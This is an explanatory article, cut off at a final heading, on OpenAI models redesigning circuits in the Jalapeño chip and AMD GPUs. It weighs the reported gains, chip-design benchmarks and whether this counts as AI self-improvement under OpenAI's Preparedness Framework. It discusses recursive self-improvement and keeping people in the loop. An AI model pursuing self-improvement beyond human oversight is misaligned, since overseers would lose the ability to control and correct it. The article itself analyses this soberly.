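# AI models that design AI chips and the self-improvement category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

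## Why did a chip-design announcement raise a question about AI self-improvement?

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a technical report on using its AI models to design chips. OpenAI wrote that the models "are quickly improving the chips that power AI". One of those chips is Jalapeño, OpenAI's processor for running AI models, developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. The others come from AMD, which competes with Nvidia in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the world's AI computing. According to webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026), the models improved AMD's designs by up to 14%, and some of the changes are already in designs that AMD has sent for manufacturing.

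OpenAI also has a written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, for measuring dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding which safeguards they require. The framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets thresholds for each. So OpenAI, which had promised to watch its models for self-improvement, was now announcing that its models had improved the hardware they run on. At the time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came near a critical threshold in cybersecurity, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

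Much of the press covered the November news as an engineering or stock-market story. EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Gain 5.3% as OpenAI Reports Chip-Design Improvements* (2026) presented the chip results and a report about graphics in the video game Grand Theft Auto VI as two things AMD's investors had to consider that day. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, led with the size of the gain, and his subheading described a year of chip development "allegedly condensed into under 5 months". Other headlines came closer to self-improvement. Schilling's German title, *KI optimiert KI-Chips*, means "AI optimises AI chips". The boldest wording came from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), whose title *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) translates as "AI begins to optimise its own 'brain'".

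A trained language model is a very large set of numbers that can run on an Nvidia chip, an AMD chip or Jalapeño. The brain metaphor is misleading in one respect, because a better chip produces the model's answers faster or more cheaply but does not make the model know more or reason better. A better chip can improve AI only indirectly, through what people (or other AI systems) do with the extra computing power.

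Readers had already encountered the idea of AI improving itself several times that year. In August, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, and asked whether to believe the people building AI who fear a violent acceleration. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered a report on how the companies that warn about self-improving AI are also working to build it.

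### From specification to working chip

A chip begins as a specification, a document that fixes what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers then write RTL (register-transfer level), which is code that describes what a circuit does in each clock cycle. The clock in a modern processor ticks billions of times a second. Between two ticks, signals run through some logic and settle in registers, small stores that hold a value until the next tick. In SystemVerilog, the language of the AMD work, a simple adder can take one line:

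`always_ff @(posedge clk) sum <= a + b;`

At each clock tick, the circuit adds `a` and `b` and stores the result in `sum`. The line specifies this behaviour but not which gates will produce it.

Synthesis software translates the RTL into logic gates chosen from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for small pieces such as a NAND gate or a one-bit register. In physical layout, more software places the cells on the silicon and routes the wires between them, while engineers check that every signal arrives before the next clock tick. At tape-out, the company sends the finished design for manufacturing. An error found after tape-out can require a new set of masks (the stencils that print the circuit) and months of waiting, so design teams put a great deal of effort into verification beforehand, checking that the RTL does what the specification demands. Manufacturing takes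 months. When the first chips come back, engineers power them on and test whether they work as designed, a stage called bring-up.

OpenAI's models did most of their work at the RTL step. They rewrote the SystemVerilog for parts of AMD's flagship GPU that were already highly optimised, as 凤凰网 reported, and in Jalapeño they changed adders, multipliers and the way a calculation is spread over clock cycles. Synthesis software already searches for small circuits, but it generally has to preserve the cycle-by-cycle behaviour that the RTL specifies. Rewriting the RTL allows further gains because it can change that behaviour, for instance by finishing a multiplication in fewer cycles, as long as the rest of the chip still works with the change. Experienced engineers have traditionally made these choices.

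The later steps matter as evidence because a circuit that looks smaller after synthesis may still fail in layout or turn out to contain a bug. The Jalapeño changes have completed every step, and OpenAI confirmed them on real silicon during bring-up. At AMD, some changes have reached tape-out, and others are in the production design files for later versions. OpenAI's report also covers an attempt at a longer stretch of the process, in which a model designs a processor core from a specification. The core follows RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute, and OpenAI used the exercise to measure how well its model handles chip design from end to end.

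Chip designers judge a circuit by its power, performance and area (PPA), meaning how much electricity it draws, how fast it works and how much silicon it covers. Improving one usually makes another worse. For example, a circuit that adds two 32-digit binary numbers can carry from one digit to the next, as people do on paper. This takes few gates but is slow, because the circuit can't finish the last digit until it has worked through all the others. Extra gates can work out the carries in advance, which makes the adder faster but also makes it bigger and increases the power it draws. Which design is better depends on what the chip is for, and a single PPA percentage means little unless the reader knows which of the quantities changed and how the designers weighed them.

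For Jalapeño, OpenAI used a narrower measure called standard-cell area, which is the silicon area that a circuit's logic gates take up once synthesis has chosen them. Suppose, for illustration, that synthesis turns a multiplier into 1,000 gates of 0.05 square micrometres each, for a standard-cell area of 50 square micrometres. If new RTL does the same multiplication with 900 such gates, the area falls to 45, a saving of 10%. The measure leaves out large memory blocks and the gaps between cells. If the multipliers fill a fifth of the chip, a 10% saving on them frees about 2% of the chip's area. Designers can use that space for more multipliers or make the chip smaller and cheaper.

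### What the computing power is for

AI companies use chips to train models on massive datasets and to run the finished models to produce answers, which is called inference. Fortune (2025) noted that Nvidia dominates the market for training, while inference can use a wider range of chips, which gives AMD and smaller firms an opening. The article covered an agreement under which OpenAI would put AMD's next generation of GPUs into very large data centres from 2026. OpenAI is therefore a major customer for the kind of chip it is helping AMD improve, and it may well get some of the gains back as computing power.

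A model runs on a chip through kernels, small programs that each carry out one heavy operation, such as attention, the step in which a language model weighs the words of a text against one another. A badly written kernel leaves much of the chip idle while it waits for data from memory, so the peak speed on a chip's data sheet can be far above what its users get. Jalapeño's designers addressed this problem in the hardware. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said that his team optimised the chip around the kernels and memory movement that matter most for frontier models. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip in June, it said the aim was to bring the speed achieved in use much closer to the theoretical peak.

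AI research uses a lot of computing power, or compute. Researchers test an idea by comparing models trained with and without it. Most ideas fail, and a team with more compute can try more of them, or try them at a scale where the results are easier to trust. The ideas that work go into a large training run, whose size also depends on the available chips. Increasingly, research also uses compute to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, including writing code and running experiments. Every step an agent takes requires inference, so a company with more inference capacity can run more agents or let each one work longer.

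This last use matters for Jalapeño, which is an inference chip. If agents do part of the research, the chips that run them are research equipment, even though OpenAI's announcement focuses on faster ChatGPT answers and cheaper products. Inference has also become a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to produce many attempts at a problem, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the good ones. How much a given gain in chips helps research depends on what else holds the research back.

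### Self-improvement through hardware and through software

The idea behind the framework's self-improvement category goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

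The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. Good's argument begins with a machine that beats humans at everything, but a weaker version of the process can start with less. A model that is good at one part of building AI can speed up that part while people do the rest. The open question is whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups or fades. OpenAI says it wants to go much further. The first goal listed in its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes building an automated AI researcher and finding ways for people "to remain part of the self-improvement loop".

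Good wrote of machines in general, but with present-day AI it helps to distinguish two routes to self-improvement. In the software loop, models find better training methods, write better code or produce faster kernels, and the gains apply to chips already in data centres. In the hardware loop, models help design better chips, which supply more compute for researchers or agents to make better models. Work on both is happening at the same time, sometimes between the same two companies. At AMD's Advancing AI 2026 event, AMD and OpenAI engineers discussed AI-assisted GPU programming and two languages for writing kernels, Triton and Gluon. A faster kernel can be used as soon as someone has tested it, but a better multiplier must first go through layout, tape-out and manufacturing.

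Both routes, better chips and better algorithms, increase effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently chips and algorithms use it. Their gains multiply. If new chips deliver 10% more computation for the same money, and a better training method needs half as much computation for the same result, a company can do 1.1 × 2 = 2.2 times as much as before on the same budget. In this made-up example, nearly all of the gain comes from software, but with other numbers it could come from hardware.

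OpenAI described something like the hardware loop in June, when it wrote that the models it serves to users are "helping improve the infrastructure used to run future models". In the same announcement, it described a flywheel in which better infrastructure leads to better models, better models bring in more customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. Most of that cycle is financial, and any growing company that reinvests its earnings could describe a similar one. OpenAI's is unusual because its models also help improve the infrastructure that future models will run on.

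In early 2025, OpenAI began using GPT-4o, released in 2024, to help design the Jalapeño chip. By June 2026, the first samples of the chip were running a much newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, in the lab. An older model had therefore helped design a chip that a newer one runs on. But the chip was still at the sample stage, so it can have contributed little or nothing to the newer model's development. For the loop to close, Jalapeño or a similar chip would have to help produce a better model than OpenAI would otherwise have had, and that model would have to be better at designing chips or at some other part of AI research.

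Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. Synthesis programs run on chips that earlier versions helped to make, and nobody called that dangerous self-improvement. OpenAI's models could be seen as one more design tool, since a gain of some percent in a circuit is typical of such tools. But synthesis software can only do synthesis, while the models that rewrote AMD's circuits are general. Their ability to improve expert engineering code might carry over to kernels, training code and experiments, where the software loop runs. If so, the chip results would matter more as a sign of what the models can do elsewhere than for the silicon they save.

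The announcement raised the question of whether a model that improves AI chips shows the capability that OpenAI said it would watch for. Because OpenAI's framework is about capabilities, the answer depends on what the models did, how much of it they did without engineers, and how the framework defines self-improvement.

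## What did OpenAI's models change in the chips, and what was gained?

Jalapeño does its arithmetic in two kinds of unit. A vector unit applies one operation across whole lists of numbers at once, such as adding two lists item by item. A matrix unit multiplies tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in running a language model. It consists largely of dot-product circuits. A dot product multiplies two lists pair by pair and adds the results, so (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) give 4 + 10 + 18 = 32.

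In the vector unit, OpenAI's models reworked the floating-point adders and multipliers, the circuits that convert numbers between formats, and the pipeline, which divides a calculation among clock cycles. (A floating-point number has digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation.) In the matrix unit, they redesigned floating-point circuits and dot products for low-precision numbers, which have few digits and so need less hardware. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), reports that the models tried different logic for the same operation, moved work between pipeline stages, let several operations share hardware, and cut the amount of data the circuit must store between stages.

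凤凰网 reported that one redesigned multiplier takes up about 15% less standard-cell area and delivers its answer in one clock cycle instead of two. One adder also shrank by about 15% but still takes two cycles. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together cut standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. These figures are close to the savings on single circuits, which suggests that the models changed a large part of each unit. If every changed circuit shrank by 15%, the changed circuits would make up 87% of the vector unit's original area (13/15) and two thirds of the matrix unit's. The shares would be smaller if some shrank by more.

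The multiplier is the more surprising of the two circuits because the new version is both faster and smaller. Engineers often spread a multiplication over two clock cycles because signals take too long to get through all the logic in one, and registers in the middle hold the half-finished result. Removing those registers saves area, but all the logic then has to finish within one cycle, and faster logic usually takes more gates. The change doesn't seem to have forced a slower clock, since OpenAI said in June that samples of the chip were running at their target frequency. The one-cycle multiplier finishes each multiplication sooner, but it doesn't double the number of multiplications per second, because a two-cycle multiplier can usually start a new one every cycle.

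The chip's successful bring-up is good evidence that the new circuits calculate correctly. But the 13% and 10% figures remain estimates, because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits for comparison. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the improved circuits let the team fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule.

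Press reports differ on which model began this work on Jalapeño in early 2025. 凤凰网 names GPT-4o, and 雷峰网 names o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI trained to reason step by step before it answers. OpenAI had released both by the end of that January, so the date doesn't rule out either. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote only that "earlier generations" of its models had helped to design and bring up the chip. Either model would be far weaker than the ones OpenAI was selling by the time it published the results.

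### One sum, two circuits

A circuit can become smaller and faster at the same time, although designers usually trade one for the other. A dot product that 雷峰网 uses as an illustration shows how. The circuit multiplies sixteen pairs of whole numbers, each eight binary digits (bits) long, and adds up the sixteen products, which have up to 16 bits each. The addition takes fifteen adders however the designer arranges them.

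In a chain, the first adder adds products 1 and 2, the next adds product 3 to that total, and so on, so the last adder waits for the fourteen before it. In a tree, eight adders work on eight pairs of products at the same time. Four adders then combine the eight sums into four, two combine those into two, and one produces the answer, so signals pass through only four adders.

Suppose an addition takes 0.1 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 0.5 nanoseconds. The tree takes 0.4 nanoseconds, so it fits into one cycle. The chain takes 1.5 nanoseconds, so the designer has to split it into three cycles of five additions each. At the two ticks in between, registers must store the running total and the products not yet added. After five additions, these are a 19-bit total and ten 16-bit products, or 179 bits. After ten additions, they are a 20-bit total and five products, or 100 bits.

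| | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Adders | 15 | 15 |
| Adders on the longest path | 15 | 4 |
| Clock cycles | 3 | 1 |
| One-bit registers between cycles | 279 | 0 |
| Total width of the adders' results, in bits | 289 | 266 |

The last row differs because most of the tree's adders handle small early sums that fit into 17 or 18 bits, while most of the chain's adders handle a running total that has already grown to 19 or 20 bits. The tree therefore has less delay, needs fewer registers and uses slightly smaller adders.

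No experienced engineer would submit that chain, and savings in real circuits are much harder to find. But the example shows a limit of synthesis software. The software can find the tree by itself if the RTL specifies only the sum, but generally not if the RTL has the circuit store a running total at two clock ticks.

Human designers have long done this kind of work. Intel's 8087 chip of 1980 depended on a 69-bit adder. Shirriff (2026) explains in *The adder at the heart of Intel's 8087 floating-point chip* that Intel's engineers divided the adder into blocks of four bits so that carries didn't have to pass through all 69 positions one at a time. This cut the number of carry steps by a factor of four.

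Many of Jalapeño's circuits handle floating-point numbers, which are harder to work with than whole numbers because the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a chip keeps three significant decimal digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Floating-point circuits must also treat infinities and invalid results, such as zero divided by zero, in prescribed ways. A model that rearranges such a circuit to make it smaller must still get all of this right.

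### Rewriting, checking and trying again

In the AMD work, OpenAI's models ran commercial chip-design software from Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of such tools. The process went roughly as follows:

1. The model reads the RTL of a block and writes a changed version.
2. Synopsys's tools check whether the new version still behaves as the old one did.
3. The tools estimate the new version's power, performance and area.
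4. The model uses the results to revise its idea or try another.

The second step checks that the new circuit gives the same results as the old one. The check is needed because a language model can write code that looks plausible but is wrong, and a chip company can't fix a faulty multiplier once the chips are made. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, so testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Equivalence-checking software instead treats the old and new circuits as logical formulas and tries to prove that no input makes their outputs differ.

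Checking that the new circuit behaves like the old one is fairly straightforward when the registers stay where they were, because the software can match each register in the old circuit with one in the new and compare the logic in between. It gets harder when the model moves a register or makes the circuit finish a calculation in fewer cycles, since some registers no longer have a counterpart. The software then has to use sequential equivalence checking, which starts both circuits from their reset state and tries to prove that every permitted sequence of inputs gives the right outputs at permitted times.

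雷峰网 gives an example of the kind of bug it can catch. Two blocks often exchange data under a rule that the sender must hold each result until the receiver is ready. If a model removes one stage of registers from the sender to save area, the circuit still passes every test in which the receiver keeps up. But if the receiver pauses just as new input arrives, the sender no longer has those registers to hold the earlier result, and may overwrite it, lose it or send it twice. Jalapeño's one-cycle multiplier needs similar care, because any neighbouring circuit built to read the answer after two cycles will read it at the wrong time unless it is changed too.

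Sequential checks can also end without an answer. If a circuit has too many possible states, the software may run out of time or memory even though the circuit is correct. According to 雷峰网, OpenAI has not said which equivalence checks it used or how many versions a model tries for each block. These details would help show how much the method costs and how often the models are wrong.

AMD already had a verification process that could accept the new RTL. Synopsys (2026) reported in July that AMD had used Synopsys's formal verification and simulation software to find bugs and check critical functions in the Instinct MI455X, a data-centre GPU.

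A circuit that passes the equivalence check may still lose its advantage in physical layout. For example, merging two groups of adders that never work at the same time lowers the gate count, but data from distant parts of the block must then reach the shared adders through longer wires and extra switches, which may cancel the savings. Similarly, speeding up a multiplier may achieve little if another step, such as rounding, then becomes the slowest in the block. OpenAI and Synopsys are now training a model called GPT-Synopsys to operate chip-design tools the way a professional engineer does. 雷峰网 expects the model's value to depend on whether it can use the tools' reports to drop hopeless candidates early, since verification and layout runs are expensive.

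### AMD's GPU and CPU

AMD's circuits were harder to improve than Jalapeño's. Jalapeño was a new chip that went from first design to tape-out in nine months, so its circuits may still have had some room for improvement. AMD's engineers had refined their GPU blocks for years, and 雷峰网 writes that at that stage even a 1% or 2% gain in power, performance and area (PPA) takes a great deal of engineering.

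OpenAI reported gains of up to 14% on these blocks. It also said that the joint work made about a year's worth of design progress in less than five months. Neither 凤凰网 nor 雷峰网 reports how the companies estimated a usual year's progress or how many people worked on the project. A comparison in calendar time can overstate the models' contribution if the project had more engineers or computing power than AMD would normally assign to those blocks.

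Some of the GPU changes have already reached tape-out, and others are being held for later versions. 凤凰网 reported that AMD verified single-digit percentage gains in PPA on key blocks of its next flagship CPU, but neither Chinese account mentions those changes reaching tape-out. The taped-out GPU changes are the strongest evidence in the AMD work because late bugs are expensive, so AMD had good reason to check the changes thoroughly, whatever it thought of the 14% figure.

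The figure is "up to" 14%, so it describes the best result, and the average over all the blocks could be much lower. Some coverage left out "up to", including Ferreira's headline, which applied the 14% to the whole GPU design.

The companies have not explained how they calculated it either. PPA combines quantities with different units, so calculating it requires choosing a formula. One possible formula is performance divided by the product of power and area. A block that is 4% faster, draws 5% less power and takes 4% less area then scores 1.04 / (0.95 × 0.96) = 1.14, a gain of 14%. A block that is 12% smaller with the same speed and power also gains 14%, although the two improvements are quite different for a customer.

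### Why 14% on a block is not a 14% faster GPU

Even if all of the 14% were speed, the GPU as a whole would speed up by less, because it spends only part of its time waiting for any one block. If a block accounts for 30% of a task's time and becomes 14% faster, the task takes 0.70 + 0.30/1.14 = 0.963 of the original time, so the GPU is about 4% faster at that task. Tasks that never use the block don't get any faster.

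A block's extra speed may also go unused. Many blocks share a clock, and the slowest path in any of them limits the clock's speed. A GPU running a language model also often waits for data from memory, and faster multipliers do little to shorten that wait. OpenAI notes in its August account of Jalapeño that the stage in which a model writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic.

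Saving power in one block could help the whole chip. Power often limits large GPUs, so if one block draws less, the chip may be able to run at a higher clock speed or keep more of its circuits active. Saving area can also make room for more compute, as it did in Jalapeño. How much AMD gains depends on the size of the improved blocks and on how the 14% divides among power, performance and area, and the companies have published neither. 凤凰网 also warns that the results apply to particular blocks and don't carry over in the same proportion to a whole GPU or CPU.

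### What the companies have not disclosed

OpenAI and AMD have not named the GPU, but it is probably a later chip than the MI455X. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that AMD was already having trouble ramping up production of the MI455X in July, whereas in November AMD had only recently sent the unnamed GPU's design for manufacturing. It could be an MI500 chip, since AMD said in July that its work with OpenAI had shaped the MI400 generation, which includes the MI455X, and now extended towards the MI500. It could also be a graphics card for games, since AMD makes those too and the word "flagship" doesn't rule them out.

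There are no measurements from finished AMD chips. The 14% is an estimate from before manufacturing, and layout, voltage or temperature may reduce it in the first chips. Jalapeño is further along, but its percentages are also estimates. Outsiders can't check the figures for either company's circuits from the designs, because the gate-level versions from before and after the changes are not public.

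The most important unknown for the question of self-improvement is how much of the work the engineers did. OpenAI says its engineers used the models to speed up development of Jalapeño. That could describe a model that worked through a list of blocks by itself for days, or a team of specialists who picked the promising circuits, told the model what to try and threw away most of the output. People may also have set the limits on timing and area, adjusted the neighbouring circuits, and decided what to do when a check was inconclusive. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's view that its models can analyse RTL almost as a senior microarchitecture engineer would. That describes the quality of the analysis, but not how independently the models worked.

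Neither Chinese account names the model that rewrote AMD's circuits. But OpenAI tested several named models on two small open-source processor cores, and those scores are easier to compare across models.

### OpenAI's stake in AMD's success

OpenAI has a large financial interest in AMD. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that it would deploy several generations of AMD GPUs, drawing 6 gigawatts in total. Deployment of the first gigawatt, using MI450-series GPUs, was due to start in the second half of 2026. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, expected the deal to bring in tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

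In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, around a tenth of the company, at a preset price close to zero. OpenAI earns the first batch of shares with the first gigawatt and further batches as its purchases grow towards six. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones for large-scale deployment. Shan and colleagues estimate that the warrant could amount to a rebate of up to 105%, which would mean the shares are worth more than OpenAI pays for the GPUs.

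Good news about AMD's chips can therefore be worth a lot to OpenAI. Once the warrant has fully vested, each $1 rise in AMD's share price adds as much as $160 million to the warrant's value, and a higher price also helps meet the vesting targets. AMD's shares rose 5.3% on the chip-design report, according to EconoTimes. AMD benefits too, since the news supports its case that its GPUs can compete with Nvidia's. Neither company is a neutral judge of the 14% figure, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

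The same ties give OpenAI a reason to want the changes to work. The 2025 agreement provided for the companies to share technical expertise, and OpenAI will run its models on AMD's future chips for years. Overstating the percentage gain might help the share price for a while, but OpenAI's data centres would then be slower or use more power than planned.

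## How well do AI models design chips under test, and what do the tests leave out?

OpenAI compared its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small 32-bit RISC-V processor cores. Anyone can download these cores, whereas outsiders can't inspect AMD's GPU circuits. PicoRV32's designer prioritized minimal size over speed, so an average instruction takes about four clock cycles. Ibex is somewhat larger and faster.

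OpenAI gave the models two tasks. In one, the model received a core's existing RTL and tried to raise the core's throughput, the number of instructions it executes per second. In the other, according to 雷峰网, the model received only a written specification and a template for the core's external connections, and had to plan the data paths and pipeline on its own. OpenAI tested five models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, in 9,881 scored runs, or about 490 for each combination of model, task and core, spread over several token budgets.

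A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. For all other designs, the score was

score = (IPC × f) / (IPC × f of the best design seen)

Here IPC is the number of instructions per cycle on test programs that the model never sees, and f is the clock frequency estimated by Yosys, an open-source synthesis program. Suppose a core completes 0.25 instructions per cycle at 400 MHz, or 100 million per second, and a model rewrites it to complete 0.8 per cycle at 300 MHz, or 240 million per second. If the best design seen completes 320 million per second, the rewritten core scores 0.75 and the original would score 0.31. A score of 1 represents only the best result seen, and an expert team might do better or worse.

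GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores when it improved existing RTL, using about 112,000 tokens per run. 凤凰网 reported that its average on PicoRV32 was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line. When it wrote RTL from a specification, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex.

GPT-6.2 Astra could have doubled GPT-6 Astra's average score by failing less often, without designing faster circuits. If GPT-6 Astra broke the core in half of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra never did, the average would double even if their working designs were equally good. Neither Chinese account separates how often the designs worked from how good the working ones were.

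Reliability also matters less to a chip company than it does on a benchmark, because the company can run a model many times and keep only the best design. A model that finds a working improvement in one run out of five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one in ten independent runs. An unreliable model can therefore still be useful if the checks catch its mistakes and another run is cheap.

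### Why the models did better from scratch

All five models scored higher on both cores when they wrote a processor from a specification than when they improved an existing one, even though designing a whole processor sounds harder than changing one.

Part of the explanation is that an existing design constrains the model. A model that edits PicoRV32 has to work within how the core stores its state, executes instructions and controls each step, and a change to one of these can break the others. PicoRV32 also takes several steps to execute each instruction, so the largest gain comes from a pipeline that overlaps instructions. Adding one means rebuilding most of the core. A model that starts from a specification can plan the pipeline from the beginning. It may also have seen many examples, since students often build small RISC-V processors and many of these designs are online.

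The new designs could also do less than the original core. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI acknowledged that a model writing from a specification could leave out performance counters or some additional instructions that the original has. Programmers use performance counters, which record events such as elapsed cycles, to find out why their software is slow. Leaving out features saves logic and can allow a faster clock, but a customer who needs those features can't use the core even if it scores well.

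The area limit is loose too. A design three times as fast as the original and fifteen times as large would beat one that is twice as fast and no larger. But on a chip that does many calculations in parallel, fifteen copies of the original core would fit in the same space as the larger design and do five times as much work. The score also doesn't include power. AMD's engineers could not have accepted gains on these terms, because they judged changes to their circuits by power, performance and area together.

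The improvements OpenAI lists for future tests include stricter functional requirements, limits on area, and timing checks after physical synthesis, which accounts for cell placement. Until these are added, the benchmark is better evidence of progress between models than of how close any of them is to an industrial designer, because all five models worked under the same loose rules.

Academic benchmarks have mostly tested a more basic skill, writing correct RTL. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) says that the existing benchmarks were saturated, with the best models scoring too high for the tests to tell them apart. Its replacement has 44 modules built from several levels of smaller modules, 89 debugging cases, and a task in which the AI writes a reference model, a software version of a circuit that engineers use to check the RTL. These are realistic jobs, but a correct circuit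 can still be slow, and it can take a long test to find that out.

### A processor that slowed down after 237 rounds

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes such a case from the University of Tokyo. Itoh and Kadomoto had AI agents turn a very simple RISC-V core into an out-of-order one, which can run later instructions while a slow one finishes, as long as they don't depend on it. They measured speed with CoreMark, a standard test program for small processors that repeats the same work as many times as the user chooses.

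Partway through, the agents added a more elaborate branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which way a program will branch so that the processor can work ahead. The modified core needed fewer cycles than the old one in a test of 10 iterations, but 9.98% more over 8,000 iterations.

| CoreMark iterations | Cycles the modified core needed, compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| 2 to 237 | 2.62% fewer |
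| 239 to 2,000 | 10.29% more |
| All 8,000 | 9.98% more |

The slowdown came from a different circuit, the load-wait predictor. An out-of-order core sometimes reads a value from memory before an earlier instruction has finished writing it, and then has to repeat the read. The load-wait predictor records the early read and makes that read wait for earlier writes from then on. In this design, only another early read could change the predictor's entry, which couldn't happen once the read always waited. So from iteration 238 on, the read waited every time and occupied a slot that other memory instructions could have used. The sudden slowdown disappeared when an agent changed the predictor to clear its entry after an early read, instead of setting it to make the read wait.

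On the averages in the table, the modified core leads until about iteration 300, so even a test 20 times as long as the original would have favoured the worse processor.

Designers use short tests because simulation is slow. Simulating all 8,000 iterations took 3.9 hours. Itoh and Kadomoto got the answer in under 25 minutes by loading the design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Preparing the design took most of that time, and the program ran for 11 seconds. An agent rejected the modified core based on two such runs, more than three hours before the full simulation confirmed the result.

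An agent that tries more candidates is more likely to find a design that does well on the short test and badly afterwards. OpenAI's benchmark keeps its test programs hidden, which stops a model from tailoring a core to them, but this doesn't help if the programs end before the design starts to do badly.

A forecast can mislead in the same way. In *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026), agents used ideas from earlier processor research to improve an out-of-order core over many iterations. In iteration 16 they proposed a new branch predictor and wrote a program to estimate its accuracy. The program forecast fewer wrong guesses, but the finished predictor made more. In iteration 22 an agent compared a new version of the estimate with records of the parent design's behavior and ruled out three possible causes. It then found that the predictor put each new entry into the first slot not yet marked as useful,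 and so overwrote recent entries before they could be marked. An infrastructure failure stopped that iteration, and iteration 24 continued from its findings.

In both projects the agents misjudged a design and then worked out why, which takes some understanding of how a processor behaves over time. Experienced engineers also ship branch predictors with unexpected problems. If a benchmark records only the final score of each run, a model gets no credit for a diagnosis that helps in the next run.

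### The dispute over Google's AlphaChip

A percentage gain also depends on which design the new one is compared with. Researchers have argued for years about such comparisons for AlphaChip, a Google system that uses reinforcement learning for chip layout. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues introduced the method in Nature in 2021. It places a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, one at a time on a grid. Other software then fills in the small cells, and the system receives a score based on estimated wire length, wire crowding and cell density. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well. Google reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts, and used the method on its own AI chips, the TPUs.

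In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, reimplemented the missing parts of the method and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, and a commercial layout tool usually did better. Igor Markov, a veteran chip-design researcher, argued that Google had chosen weak baselines and had not disclosed enough for others to repeat its results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training (in which the system first trains on other chips), used much less computing power and stopped training too early. They also pointed out that AlphaChip had by then helped lay out three generations of TPUs.

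Google's objections about pre-training and computing power are serious, since a learning system that hasn't had its usual training will do worse. But using the layouts in production doesn't refute the critics. It shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but an older, cheaper method might have produced equally good ones. The AMD results leave a similar question open. The gain of up to 14% is relative to AMD's existing circuits, and the companies have not reported what AMD's engineers or a conventional search program would have achieved with the same time and computing power.

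The choice of measure can also change which core ranks higher. The final Tokyo core scores 5.61 CoreMark iterations per second for each megahertz of clock speed, 12% more than the published figure for NaxRiscv, an open-source core designed by people. But NaxRiscv runs at 155 MHz and the Tokyo core at 130 MHz, so NaxRiscv completes more iterations per second, about 778 to 731. It also needs fewer than half as many FPGA logic elements. Part of NaxRiscv's lead may come from the faster grade of FPGA it was tested on, and the two projects used different memory and compiler settings. The agents' improvement on their own first core is much clearer, since that core completed only about 34 iterations per second.

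The startup Architect Labs made a far larger claim on the same day as OpenAI's report. Its *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) presented a processor with a new instruction set, for which the company's AI systems had worked on everything from the compiler to the final layout. The company reported 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core across 25 test programs. It had held back 15 of these programs until the final evaluation, and on those the ratio was 3.83, according to Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026). The ratio on the other ten must therefore have been around six.

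So tuning to known programs seems to have inflated the headline number, though most of the lead survived on programs that the AI had not tuned for. The comparison has other limits. Frostbite was compared with a core that executes instructions in order, which makes that core simpler than those in a modern laptop or server, and Frostbite's figures come from before manufacturing. Existing software would also need translating for the new instruction set. Even so, holding back 15 programs is good practice, and it lets readers correct the headline number, which they can't do with the "up to 14%" figure.

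### What people still did

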